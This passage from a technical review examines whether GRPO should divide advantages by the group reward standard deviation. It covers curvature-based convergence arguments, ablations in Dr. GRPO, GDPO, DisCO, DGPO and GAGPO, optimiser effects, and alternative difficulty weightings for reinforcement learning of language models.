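Dividing by σ also affects the balance between skills when their rewards have different scales. *OneThinker* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on image and video tasks ranging from mathematics problems, with rewards of 0 or 1, to drawing a box around an object, with a reward equal to the overlap with the correct box. When the overlap rewards vary less than the mathematics rewards, the mathematics questions have larger centred rewards, and dividing by σ removes this difference.

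Feng and colleagues therefore argue that the division distorts the balance between easy and hard questions within a task, but that dropping it lets tasks with widely varying rewards dominate the others. *GoLongRL* (2026), on training models to handle long texts, likewise concludes that without the division, the reward variance within a question mainly determines the size of its gradient. That argument assumes that answers' scores have similar lengths across tasks, but measurements by Wu and colleagues cast doubt on this. Feng and colleagues and *GoLongRL* both propose using one divisor per task.

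In one experiment, the model learned to format its output correctly only when trained with the division. *GDPO* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. The share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 5% before training to 76% with the division, and fell to 0% without it.

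*GDPO* attributes the failure to unstable training. The scale of the rewards may be another cause. If all answers in a group earn the same reward for correctness and differ only in format, σ may be small, so dividing by it enlarges the differences, as it does when a KL penalty is part of the reward. Without the division, such groups could have little effect on training compared with groups in which correctness varies. In either case, the result concerns combined rewards and provides little evidence of how the division affects easy and hard questions when answers are marked only right or wrong.

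## The case for the division as a step-size rule

Critics call the division by σ a bias because it changes the objective. In the main theoretical defence, Ge and colleagues treat the division as a way to choose step lengths. They argue that the variance of a question's rewards reflects the curvature of its solve rate with respect to the model's parameters, and that the gradients of different questions barely overlap. If so, training should converge faster with a separate step length for each question than with a shared one.

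### Curvature and step length

The gradient gives the slope of the solve rate at the current parameters, and curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. When curvature is low, the slope is still about right after a long step, but when it is high, a long step can overshoot the maximum and lower the solve rate. A standard rule therefore multiplies the gradient by 1/L, where L is the highest curvature that might occur along the step. If all questions share one multiplier, the question with the highest curvature determines how large that multiplier can safely be.

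For a question with only two possible answers, the solve rate plotted against the log-odds of the correct answer is an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat where the solve rate is close to 0 or 1, and a small move there hardly changes its slope. This suggests taking longer steps on very easy and very hard questions, as dividing by σ does.

### Variance as a stand-in for curvature

Ge and colleagues prove their results for a log-linear model, much simpler than a language model. Each possible answer has a fixed list of features, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the weights. Each question has exactly one correct answer. If X is the largest norm of any question's table of features, the curvature of p is at most

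4X²p(1−p).

This ceiling falls from X² at p = 0.5 to 0.19X² at p = 0.05. Real questions have many correct answers, since differently worded solutions can end in the same number, but this matters little because a similar proof gives the same ceiling with 6 in place of 4. Assuming fixed features is a bigger simplification, because training a language model also changes its features.

The variance only limits how large the curvature can be, however. For the question with two answers, the curvature in log-odds is p(1−p)|1 − 2p|. It is zero at p = 0.5, where the variance is highest, and peaks near p = 0.21 and p = 0.79. The variance approximates the curvature well only when p is near 0 or 1.

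As an empirical check, Ge and colleagues compared reward variance with Fisher information, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the answers' probabilities. The average correlation was 0.34 within the same training iteration (p-value 0.008), so one quantity accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Between different iterations, the correlation was about zero. The estimate of Fisher information also doesn't use the rewards, so it doesn't measure the curvature of the solve rate itself. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* tracks curvature more directly during training and uses it to select data.

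### Overlap between questions

The convergence theorem assumes that feature vectors from different questions are orthogonal, so an update on one question leaves all other solve rates unchanged. This excludes the trade-offs between questions that make the weighting matter. It also excludes generalisation, because practice on one question could never help with another.

Ge and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of 100 GSM8K questions, across all 4,950 pairs, at three points in training. A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

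| Training step | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 | Positive cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.045 | 97.7% of pairs | 50.5% of pairs |
| 260 | 0.039 | 0.066 | 80.3% | 72.7% |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.130 | 52.4% | 66.4% |

The average overlap between two questions' gradients is small, but the overlaps add up across many questions. Suppose all 100 gradients have the same length and the program takes one small step along each. With a mean cosine of 0.056, the steps for the other 99 questions together change an average question's solve rate about 5.5 times as much as its own step does. At step 260 the ratio is 3.9. The questions are close to independent in this sense only at the start of training.

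The measurements don't separate pairs that share a skill from pairs that don't, and two random GSM8K questions may have little in common. Gradients overlap when the same change to the model favours correct answers over wrong ones in both questions. If the model often forgets to convert minutes into hours, two problems that require the conversion should have similar gradients, and two near-copies should have almost identical ones. Questions that look alike can also conflict, since rounding up is correct when counting the buses needed for a trip but wrong when counting the boxes a factory can fill. Near-orthogonality is least plausible among questions that share a skill, where we would hope that practice on some improves the others.

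Ge and colleagues also prove convergence under a weaker condition, which allows some overlap but requires that no two questions have opposed gradients. They consider this condition satisfied throughout training, but about half of the pairs of questions had opposed gradients at the start and about a third did at step 500.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem also assumes that the program draws one question at random for each step and knows its gradient exactly. Let n be the number of questions, T the number of steps and p₀ a question's initial solve rate. Without the division and with a multiplier of 1/X², the smallest expected squared length of the question's gradient during the run is at most

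2n(1 − p₀)X²/T.

With the division and a multiplier of 2/(5X²), the limit is the same expression times C, where C is 5/2 times the average of σ over the run (strictly, of an upper bound on σ). On average over the questions, the division gives the better guarantee if the average σ is below 0.4, which is the σ of a single question at p = 0.2 or p = 0.8. If every question stayed at p = 0.5, C would be 1.25 and the division would make the guarantee worse.

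The gradient is short when the model almost always solves the question and also when it almost never does, so a guarantee of a short gradient does not show that the model has learned to solve it.

The theorem also compares upper bounds, so the method with the lower bound may not be the faster one. For the update without division, the proof assumes the maximum curvature X² everywhere. This assumption understates the progress of each step by up to a factor of two on questions where the curvature is much lower.

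### Standard deviation or variance

If the curvature is at most proportional to the variance σ², the 1/L rule suggests dividing by the variance rather than by σ. Ge and colleagues arrive at σ because a step can lead to parameters where the curvature is higher. They show that the curvature is at most 2.5X²σ for all parameters within a distance of σ/X. To bound how much p can change over that distance, they use the steepest slope p could have anywhere. This is too cautious for very easy and very hard questions, where the slope is small.

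Another of the paper's lemmas gives a tighter result by limiting the length of ∇p to 2Xσ². The gradient of the log-odds, ∇p/σ², therefore has a length of at most 2X. Dividing ∇p by the variance and using a step size of 1/(8X²) gives the step ∇p/(8X²σ²). Its length is at most 1/(4X), so it changes the log-odds by at most 0.5 and multiplies p(1−p) by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The curvature therefore stays below 6.6X²σ² along the whole step. The table compares the guaranteed gains in p from one step, in units of the squared length of ∇p divided by X².

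| Divisor | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 2.01 |
| Variance | 0.29 | 0.82 | 1.55 | 7.42 |

Dividing by the variance gives a better guarantee than dividing by the standard deviation when p is below 0.16 or above 0.84. The curvature argument therefore supports longer steps on extreme questions, but not GRPO's divisor in particular. For the questions where adapting the step size matters most, it is a better argument for the log-odds objective than for the arcsine objective.

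Sampling noise may be a better reason to divide by σ rather than by the variance. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't account for this noise. In the earlier example of equally long scores at right angles, dividing by σ gives every mixed group an update of the same length. Dividing by the variance would make the update from a group with one success in eight about 1.5 times as long as the update from an evenly split group, and much of that extra length could be noise.

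### The training runs

The 1.5-billion-parameter runs on GSM8K used 64 questions per step and a learning rate chosen from a sweep of 45 runs. The three methods performed about equally during the first 100 steps, but their performance differed by step 300.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy, step 300 | GSM8K, hard, step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 95% | 85% |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 93% | 80% |
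| None | 92% | 78% |

After that the gaps stopped widening. On the easy set, accuracy was already close to its ceiling. The gradient cosines were also becoming more spread out, which Ge and colleagues suggest may have limited the benefit.

Over three runs per method, GRPO finishes ahead of division by the batch's standard deviation by about 3.0 standard errors on the easy set, 1.8 on the hard set and 3.2 on MATH level 2. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient, so the two methods differ mostly in the relative weight they give to questions in the same batch. With groups of eight, those weights differ by a factor of at most about 1.5.

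The link to the theorem is weaker. C was below 1 throughout training, including the first 100 steps, when the division made no visible difference. Ge and colleagues conclude that C < 1 is necessary but not sufficient, and that the questions still producing updates must also differ in σ. At the end of training, C was 0.28 on the easy set and 0.45 on the hard set, so the theorem predicts a larger speed-up on the easy set. The measured gap was larger on the hard set, though the accuracy ceiling may explain this. Solved questions also lower C because their σ is zero, even though the division has no effect on them.

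The evidence from a 7-billion-parameter model is mixed. After 400 steps of training on MATH problems of levels 3 to 5, the normalised update scored about 2 points higher than division by the batch's standard deviation, and about 6 points higher than no division, on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. Each method had only one run, and individual measurements on this small test were noisy. In the runs mentioned earlier, on MATH problems of all levels, the divisor made no clear difference. In the abstract of a 2025 workshop version, Ge and colleagues reported that normalisation consistently helped on synthetic tasks, but they gave no figures.

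### Drawing questions in proportion to σ

Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, short for importance-sampling GRPO, which draws each question with a probability proportional to its σ and then divides its update by σ. Write σᵢ and pᵢ for the standard deviation and solve rate of question i, and S for the sum of σ over all questions. The expected update is

Σ (σᵢ/S) × (∇pᵢ/σᵢ) = (1/S) Σ ∇pᵢ.

The two factors of σᵢ cancel, and S is the same for every question. IS-GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the average solve rate, just as the unnormalised update does. With one question at p = 0.5 and another at p = 0.05, the program draws the first 70% of the time and multiplies its gradient by 2, and draws the second 30% of the time and multiplies its gradient by 4.59. The sampling probability times the multiplier is 1.39 for both questions, so their gradients get equal weight on average.

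The convergence guarantee for IS-GRPO doesn't require different questions to have orthogonal gradients. It has the same form as the guarantee for plain ascent, and Ge and colleagues find it tighter in practice. They acknowledge that this comparison is approximate, because they measured the relevant quantities for both methods along an IS-GRPO run, while the guarantee for plain ascent depends on plain ascent's own run.

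The cancellation is exact only if the program uses the same σ for drawing and dividing. If it draws questions by their true σ but divides by the standard deviation of each new group of eight, the weights are the finite-group difficulty weights multiplied by σ. These are 0.93 at p = 0.5 and 0.54 at p = 0.05, so the harder question counts for less than in the average solve rate.

In practice, the program estimates σ from earlier groups and does not draw questions whose estimate is zero. This saves computation on solved questions, but it can also exclude hard ones. At p = 0.05, most groups of eight contain no correct answers and so give an estimate of zero. If the program never draws the question again, it can't correct that estimate.

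Ge and colleagues tested IS-GRPO in the 7-billion-parameter runs on MATH problems of all levels, with 16 questions per step and eight answers per question. The table shows accuracy on the 256 training problems, averaged over steps 400, 450 and 500. The standard deviation across three repetitions was 0.6 points for every method.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IS-GRPO | 87.1% |
| No division | 86.1% |
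| Division by the group's standard deviation | 85.9% |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | 85.4% |

IS-GRPO beat training without the division by one point, about two standard errors, on problems the model had trained on. At step 50 the lead was 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3 across repetitions. By then the program had sampled every problem at least once and could stop drawing those the model always solved. Ge and colleagues attribute IS-GRPO's advantage to this selection. None of the other three methods skipped solved problems, so the result is better evidence for choosing questions by σ than for dividing by it.

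## What experiments show when the division is removed

Few published comparisons of training with and without the division by σ isolate its effect. Some also remove response-length normalisation in the same run. Others keep a learning rate that suited the normalised update, although removing the division makes the advantages smaller when rewards are 0 or 1.

### Two removals in Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and tested both trained models on five mathematics benchmarks. In both runs, answers became longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length, and its wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter, at similar accuracy. A comparison on a Llama model showed the same difference in length.

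Response-length normalisation is the more likely cause, since it penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. Dividing by σ scales every advantage in a group equally, so it can't favour long answers over short ones to the same question. It could still affect length indirectly, because hard questions tend to get long answers and the division gives those questions extra weight.

Evidence from PPO suggests that the indirect route is unimportant. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, also produced longer and longer answers. Both used PPO, which has no group standard deviation, but their code divided each answer's loss by its length. Liu and colleagues found the same length divisor in all five PPO implementations they inspected.

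In the main result for Dr. GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 questions. It averaged 51.4% over the five benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for SimpleRL-Zero and 43.0% for Open-Reasoner-Zero under the same limit on answer length. None of the three models was trained with division by a group's standard deviation, so the Dr. GRPO model's lead must come from something else, such as the training questions or the prompt format.

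### Step size and the optimiser

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that when a group has a single success or a single failure, removing the division shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of eight and about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. In an evenly split group the factor is 2 at any size, so the average reduction during training is smaller.

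They also warn that removing the length divisor has a far larger effect in the opposite direction, increasing the loss by a factor of about 1,000 to 30,000. That would be true if the program summed the tokens' contributions without dividing by anything. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length. With a maximum of 3,000 tokens, each token of a 1,000-token answer gets a third of its GRPO weight. Removing the standard-deviation division also makes the update smaller, and for a group with one success in eight, the two changes together shrink it by a factor of about 9.

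In plain gradient ascent, making an update nine times smaller has the same effect as making the learning rate nine times lower. A run without division by the standard deviation could therefore perform worse only because it had made less progress in the same number of steps. Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which partly solves this problem. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient in the run is nine times smaller, the numerator and denominator both shrink by a factor of nine and the step stays the same.

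Adam can't restore the questions' relative weights, because it only receives the sum of their gradients. For the earlier two groups of eight, with one and four correct answers, the factors in front of the contrasts are 0.331 and 0.5 with the division, and 0.109 and 0.25 without it. Doubling the unnormalised update brings the second group's factor back to 0.5, but the first group's only to 0.219. The experiment should measure this remaining gap, which is the difficulty weighting.

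Adam also doesn't fully correct for a factor that changes during training. Suppose all solve rates rise from 0.5 to 0.95 while the contrasts keep their length. In large groups, the normalised update shrinks to 44% of its original size and the unnormalised one to 19%. With common settings, Adam averages squared gradients over about a thousand steps, which is longer than most of the runs described here. Late in training, the average still includes the large early gradients, so the run without the division takes smaller steps, as if its learning rate had decayed faster.

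Removing the division affects other parts of the training program that have fixed scales. Many programs cap the length of the gradient before passing it to Adam, and a cap that shortens the gradient for many batches with the division may shorten it for none without. In groups of eight, removing the division also makes a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient two to three times as strong relative to the rewards. No optimiser can correct this, because the balance between reward and penalty is part of the objective.

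In an extreme case, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so all advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained. The model soon produced answers of fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty.

Batch-level normalisation is therefore a better control than no division. Its divisor shrinks when rewards become more uniform across the batch, which keeps step sizes similar without reweighting the questions. The GSM8K runs of Ge and colleagues had both this control and a tuned learning rate. Judging by their stated settings, the ablations below had neither.

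### Tool calls with two summed rewards

Removing the division had its largest effect in *GDPO*, where the model lost correct formatting. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 100 steps on 4,000 examples of calling software tools, with four answers per question. The training settings came from an existing recipe for GRPO. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

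| | Before training | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, live tests | 37.9% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy, non-live tests | 15.6% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| Accuracy, multi-turn tests | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Average accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 0% |

The small difference in average accuracy hides a loss on the live tests and a gain on the non-live ones.

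*GDPO* tested whether removing the division would help by preserving differences between total rewards, a reason unrelated to difficulty. If two rewards of 0 or 1 are added together, an answer can earn 0, 1 or 2. In a group of two answers, the division gives totals of 0 and 1 the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so meeting both requirements counts no more than meeting one. Without the division, the gap between the two advantages is twice as large for totals of 0 and 2 as for totals of 0 and 1. *GDPO* found that keeping this distinction did not help.

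In the experiment, the reward for format was 0 or 1, but the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3. One group of four answers might make equally good calls, with only one answer in the right format. Another group of four might all have the same format, with one answer scoring 3 for its calls and the others scoring −3.

| | Only format differs | Only correctness differs |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 0.433 | 2.60 |
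| Advantages without the division | +0.75 and −0.25 | +4.5 and −1.5 |
| Advantages with the division | +1.73 and −0.58 | +1.73 and −0.58 |

Dividing by σ gives format and correctness the same influence in these two groups, while removing the division gives correctness six times as much influence as format. In groups of four with 0/1 rewards, σ is either 0.433 or 0.5 whenever the group contains both rewards, so difficulty can change the divisor by only about 15%. The ablation therefore mostly tests the effect of giving one reward a much larger scale than another.

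The training curves fit this explanation. Without the division, the reward for correct calls ended higher than with GRPO, but the reward for format never improved. GDPO, the paper's proposed method, divides each reward by its own group standard deviation before adding the rewards together. It reached 80.7% correct format and 32.8% accuracy.

A low weight slows learning but does not reverse it, so scale alone doesn't explain why the rate of correct format fell from 4.7% to zero. Perhaps outputs that ignored the required structure happened to contain better calls, so training on correctness taught the model to stop using the structure. The size of the advantages may also have contributed to the instability that *GDPO* gives as the cause. In the group where only correctness differs, σ is greater than 1, so removing the division makes the advantages 2.6 times larger, whereas with 0/1 rewards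 it makes them smaller.

### A second attempt at a maze

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, study models that can try again after a checker rejects an answer. To achieve a high probability of success within K attempts, they derive a leave-one-out update that does not divide by the standard deviation, and prove that it is unbiased under certain assumptions. In their experiments they divide anyway, because they observe that doing so "improves optimization". They choose a two-attempt maze task for an ablation.

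The maze task uses right-or-wrong rewards. The model sees a maze drawn in text characters and answers with a string of moves, which a program follows to check the answer. Ildiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mazes, sampling 16 sequences of attempts per maze. With groups of 16, the division can give the hardest mazes at most twice the weight of a maze whose results are evenly split between right and wrong.

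In two of the three methods compared, the division also changes the relative weight of first and second attempts, because these methods normalise each attempt separately, using only the sequences that reach it. Suppose that eight of the 16 sequences solve a maze at the first attempt, and one of the remaining eight solves it at the second. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first attempts and 0.331 for the second, so the division increases the weight of second attempts relative to first attempts by about half.

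That shift could help even if all mazes were equally difficult. Ildiz and colleagues find that their method does best largely because it improves second attempts, so giving them extra weight is plausibly useful. If the division helps on this task, the result is therefore weaker evidence for weighting hard questions more.

Speed also matters more here than in a long run, because one pass through 10,000 mazes in batches of 256 takes about 39 batches. On the smallest mazes, all three methods with the division ended with nearly perfect success rates, so they differ in how quickly they got there.

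### Household tasks and online shopping

In *GAGPO*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train models to act over many steps in two simulated environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. WebShop is an online shop in which the model must find a suitable product. Their method, GAGPO, also divides by a group standard deviation, but it calculates that standard deviation from a different quantity.

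GRPO normalises the rewards of whole attempts. GAGPO first calculates an advantage for every step by comparing how attempts continued from the same situation. It then pools the steps of all attempts at one task, subtracts their mean advantage and divides by their standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues say they do this because scales differ between tasks, and they reject batch-level normalisation because it mixes unlike tasks.

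This standard deviation depends on how quickly attempts succeed as well as whether they succeed, so it doesn't measure difficulty in the way that σ does. GAGPO discounts a reward by 5% for each step of delay. If the only reward comes at the end, an attempt that succeeds after 10 steps is worth 0.63 at its first step, and one that succeeds after 20 steps is worth 0.38. A group in which every attempt succeeds produces no update in GRPO, but in GAGPO it still produces one that favours shorter attempts. Taking this normalisation out of GAGPO would remove a centring step as well as a division, and would change how much speed counts relative to success, so any resulting drop in performance could not be attributed to the difficulty weight.

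A more relevant comparison is between two of the same paper's baselines, GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE, which is the unnormalised update up to a constant. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-Instruct models of two sizes. The first six rows are ALFWorld task types.

| | 1.5B, leave-one-out | 1.5B, GRPO | 7B, leave-one-out | 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 88.3% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 85.9% |
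| Look | 52.8% | 66.7% | 78.2% | 69.5% |
| Clean | 71.0% | 80.2% | 87.3% | 82.7% |
| Heat | 62.8% | 69.6% | 81.3% | 73.7% |
| Cool | 66.4% | 58.7% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| Pick2 | 56.9% | 67.6% | 48.9% | 62.6% |
| All of ALFWorld | 69.7% | 70.3% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| WebShop | 52.1% | 66.4% | 65.7% | 66.8% |

Neither method is clearly better across ALFWorld overall. But GRPO is ahead by 11 and 14 points on Pick2, which is the hardest task type for the 7B model and among the hardest for the smaller one, and it is behind on Pick, the easiest. Extra weight on hard questions would produce such a trade-off, but the GSM8K results of Ge and colleagues showed no sign of a trade-off.

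I would not put much weight on this pattern. The standard deviations between runs on Pick2 are as high as 11 points. For the 7B model, GRPO scores lower on Heat and Cool, although the untrained model almost always failed at both. Ranking task types by one method's scores also creates some of the pattern by chance, because if that method was unlucky on a type, the type will look hard and the other method will look better on it.

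Zhu and colleagues ran GRPO themselves but took the leave-one-out results from the earlier paper that introduced GiGPO, another of their baselines. They kept the models, environments and evaluation the same, but small differences between implementations could account for a few points. The 14-point gap on WebShop with the smaller model is harder to explain this way. WebShop awards partial scores, and if the training reward did the same, σ would depend on more than the solve rate there too.

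Any effect of the division is small compared with the effect of judging steps individually. GAGPO, which judges steps individually, scored 93.5% and 95.6% on ALFWorld, more than 20 points above GRPO at both model sizes.

### What developers choose

Developers differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation. DeepSeek introduced the division with GRPO, but *GDPO* reports that the company's later model DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves it out for the reason Liu and colleagues gave. The following table lists some developers' choices and the reasons given for them.

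| Method or model | Divisor | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | None | Avoids a weighting by difficulty |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | Avoids a weighting by difficulty |
| Mistral's Magistral | Standard deviation of the minibatch | Avoids a separate divisor for each question |
| *Learning to Correct* | Standard deviation of the group | Better optimisation in practice |
| GAGPO | Standard deviation of the group's step advantages | Differences in scale between tasks |
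| GDPO | Standard deviation of each reward in the group, then of the batch | Keeps rewards distinct and the overall scale stable |

Developers who drop the group divisor cite the objective, while those who keep it cite stability or scale. Both reasons can hold, because a divisor that distorts the weights of questions can still keep the steps at a useful size. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead is an attempt to control step size without distorting the weights. Leaving out GDPO's final division by the batch's standard deviation occasionally made training fail, which supports the concern about scale.

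Users of TRL and SWIFT, the training libraries mentioned earlier, can turn the division on or off with a setting. *GDPO* provides implementations for TRL, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL and verl, another widely used library.

### Why the results differ

With right-or-wrong rewards, removing the division has mostly changed final accuracy by a few points or less, and not always in the same direction. Liu and colleagues found similar accuracy with and without it, though they also removed length normalisation. Ge and colleagues found that the division helped on GSM8K but made no clear difference on MATH problems of all levels. The overall ALFWorld scores also differ by less than three points. The theory predicts effects this small when groups are small.

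The clearest large effects come from other kinds of reward, and they go in opposite directions. In *GDPO*, the division helped because it gave a small reward for format the same influence as a large one for correctness. In the forecasting experiments of Ye and colleagues, it hurt because the spread of scores depended on which event occurred. In both cases σ measured something other than how often the model solves a question, so neither result shows whether hard and easy questions should count for more.

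Tuning probably accounts for some of the remaining differences. A study that removes the division but keeps GRPO's other settings favours GRPO, because those settings were chosen for advantages of the size GRPO produces. Results also depend on when a study stops. In the GSM8K runs of Ge and colleagues, the runs with the division did better on hard questions, but their lead shrank by more than half between steps 300 and 500.

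Group size limits what any of these comparisons can show about difficulty. Among the ablations with right-or-wrong rewards, those with a stated group size used 4 to 16 answers per question, which is too few to produce the strong weighting that the large-group formula describes.

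## Other ways to weight questions by difficulty

Dividing by σ and not dividing are two of many possible weightings. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, each weighting is a function of the solve rate p. If training does gradient ascent on the average of some function F(p), the difficulty weight is F′(p) and the effective gradient weight is p(1−p)F′(p).

Based on this, Thrampoulidis and colleagues propose picking F and then multiplying each centred reward by F′(μ), where μ is the group's share of correct answers. In existing GRPO code, this means multiplying the usual advantage by F′(μ)√(μ(1−μ)), which takes about one line. The last column of the table gives the difficulty weight at solve rates of 0.05 and 0.95 as a multiple of its value at 0.5.

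| Method | Difficulty weight | Effective gradient weight | Objective | At 0.05 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | p(1−p) | p | 1 and 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1−p)) | √(p(1−p)) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 2.29 and 2.29 |
| Division by the variance | 1/(p(1−p)) | 1 | log(p/(1−p)) | 5.26 and 5.26 |
| Skew-R | √((1−p)/p) | (1−p)√(p(1−p)) | arcsin(√p) + √(p(1−p)) | 4.36 and 0.23 |
| Rejection sampling | 1/p | 1−p | log p | 10 and 0.53 |
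| Pass@K | K(1−p)^(K−1) | Kp(1−p)^K | 1 − (1−p)^K | 6.86 and 0.001 (K = 4) |

The recipe is approximate in small groups because it uses μ in place of p. Davis and Recht show that groups of G answers can match an objective exactly if the objective is a polynomial in p of degree at most G. Pass@K meets this condition when K is at most G. The arcsine, logarithmic and log-odds objectives have difficulty weights with no upper limit, so no finite group size can match them exactly.

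### Three routes to the log-odds

Three proposals produce the weighting in the third row of the table. Davis and Recht divide the centred rewards by their variance. The basic version of DisCO, by Li and colleagues, raises a measure of how likely the model is to give the correct answers and lowers the same measure for the wrong ones, with no factor that depends on the question's difficulty. DGPO, by Dai and colleagues, divides by the mean absolute deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is 2μ(1 − μ), or twice the variance. When one answer in eight is correct, DGPO's advantages are +4 for the correct answer and −0.57 for each wrong one, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO. When half the answers are correct, both methods give +1 and −1.

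The two divisors agree because the rewards are 0 and 1. If a correct answer earned 10 instead of 1, dividing by the variance would make every advantage a tenth as large, while dividing by the mean absolute deviation, as DGPO does, would leave the advantages unchanged. DGPO's divisor is therefore safer for rewards on other scales.

Small groups also limit the extra weight that hard questions get from dividing by the variance. This division multiplies the contrast by the same factor in every mixed group, so a question's difficulty weight is its chance of producing a mixed group divided by p(1−p). This weight approaches G as p approaches 0. With eight answers, the hardest questions get at most about twice the weight of an evenly split one, compared with 1.43 times in GRPO. With 64 answers, the limits are 16 times for division by the variance and 4 times for GRPO.

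### DisCO with and without its other changes

Li and colleagues tested the weighting alone by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that omits the factor √(p(1−p)) but keeps GRPO's clipping and KL penalty. Without the factor, the share of questions the model always solved rose faster, and the share it never solved fell lower. They take this to confirm that GRPO's weighting slows learning.

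The comparison is well targeted but provides limited evidence. Both measures count questions at the ends of the range, where the variant adds the most weight, so they can't detect a decline in the middle. The paper's benchmark tables don't include the variant. With eight answers per question, omitting the factor also makes the reward part of the update two to three times as large, so the KL penalty is relatively weaker.

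The complete DisCO method also drops clipping and replaces the fixed KL penalty with one that is zero until the model has moved a set distance from the version that sampled the answers. For each question, it puts most of the penalty for wrong answers on the ones the model is most likely to give. Li and colleagues motivate this last change with a question that has one correct answer and a hundred wrong ones. If only one wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the correct answer ranks above 99% of the wrong ones, but the model will usually give that wrong answer instead.

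Li and colleagues trained two models on about 40,300 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy at each method's best checkpoint. TRPA is an earlier method that they classify as also free of difficulty bias.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 59.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.3% | 57.5% |
| DAPO, without dynamic sampling | 47.3% | 57.0% |
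| TRPA | 47.0% | 57.8% |
| DisCO, using likelihood ratios | 52.4% | 62.7% |
| DisCO, using log-likelihoods | 53.3% | 62.5% |

The weighting can't account for all of DisCO's lead of up to 7.6 points over GRPO. When Li and colleagues put clipping back into the basic version of DisCO, the model's outputs lost their variety and its accuracy fell, even though the weight on the contrast stayed constant. Without clipping, the basic version still beat every rival method they trained, but the full version did better on average in every setting. Removing the difficulty bias does not reliably help by itself, since TRPA beat GRPO by 1.3 points with the smaller model but scored 1.4 points below it with the larger one.

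Dr. GRPO scored below GRPO at both sizes. This is expected if Li and colleagues' diagnosis is right, since omitting the division worsens the imbalance they object to. But Dr. GRPO also drops response-length normalisation, so the result only weakly supports their diagnosis.

### DGPO's two steps

DGPO balances the updates with its new divisor, then applies a second weight that is larger for harder questions. This weight is proportional to e^(−μ/T), and DGPO rescales it to average 1 over the mixed groups in a batch. The temperature T controls how much the weight varies with difficulty. With the default T = 2, the hardest question in a batch gets at most 1.65 times the weight of the easiest.

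Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems and added DGPO's components one at a time. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | Gain from the added step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.61% | |
| Loss averaged only over tokens from mixed groups | 37.71% | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute deviation as the divisor | 38.65% | 0.94 |
| Extra weight on hard questions, T = 2 | 39.79% | 1.14 |

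DGPO also averages the loss over mixed groups only, which could confound the comparison. In the second row, this change alone has almost no effect, so the gain of 0.94 points is a fairly direct estimate of the benefit of moving from the arcsine objective to the log-odds.

It is less clear how far to trust the estimate. At T = 10, the hardest questions get at most 1.11 times the weight of the easiest, yet accuracy was 39.27%, 0.62 points higher than without the weighting. At T = 1, where the ratio can reach 2.7, the gain was only 0.38 points. It is hard to see why nearly equal weights would add over half a point, and more than steeper weights do, unless separate training runs of the same method vary by about that much. Dai and colleagues repeated each evaluation up to 32 times, which reduces noise in the test scores but not the variation between training runs.

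The evidence for the combined effect of the two steps looks stronger. DGPO beat GRPO by 1.3 to 2.2 points on four language models and raised accuracy on geometry problems with diagrams from 57.4% to 60.0%. Changing the questions had a larger effect than changing their weights. When Dai and colleagues added harder rewritten versions of the MATH problems and trained with ordinary GRPO, average accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

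### Weights that favour hard questions

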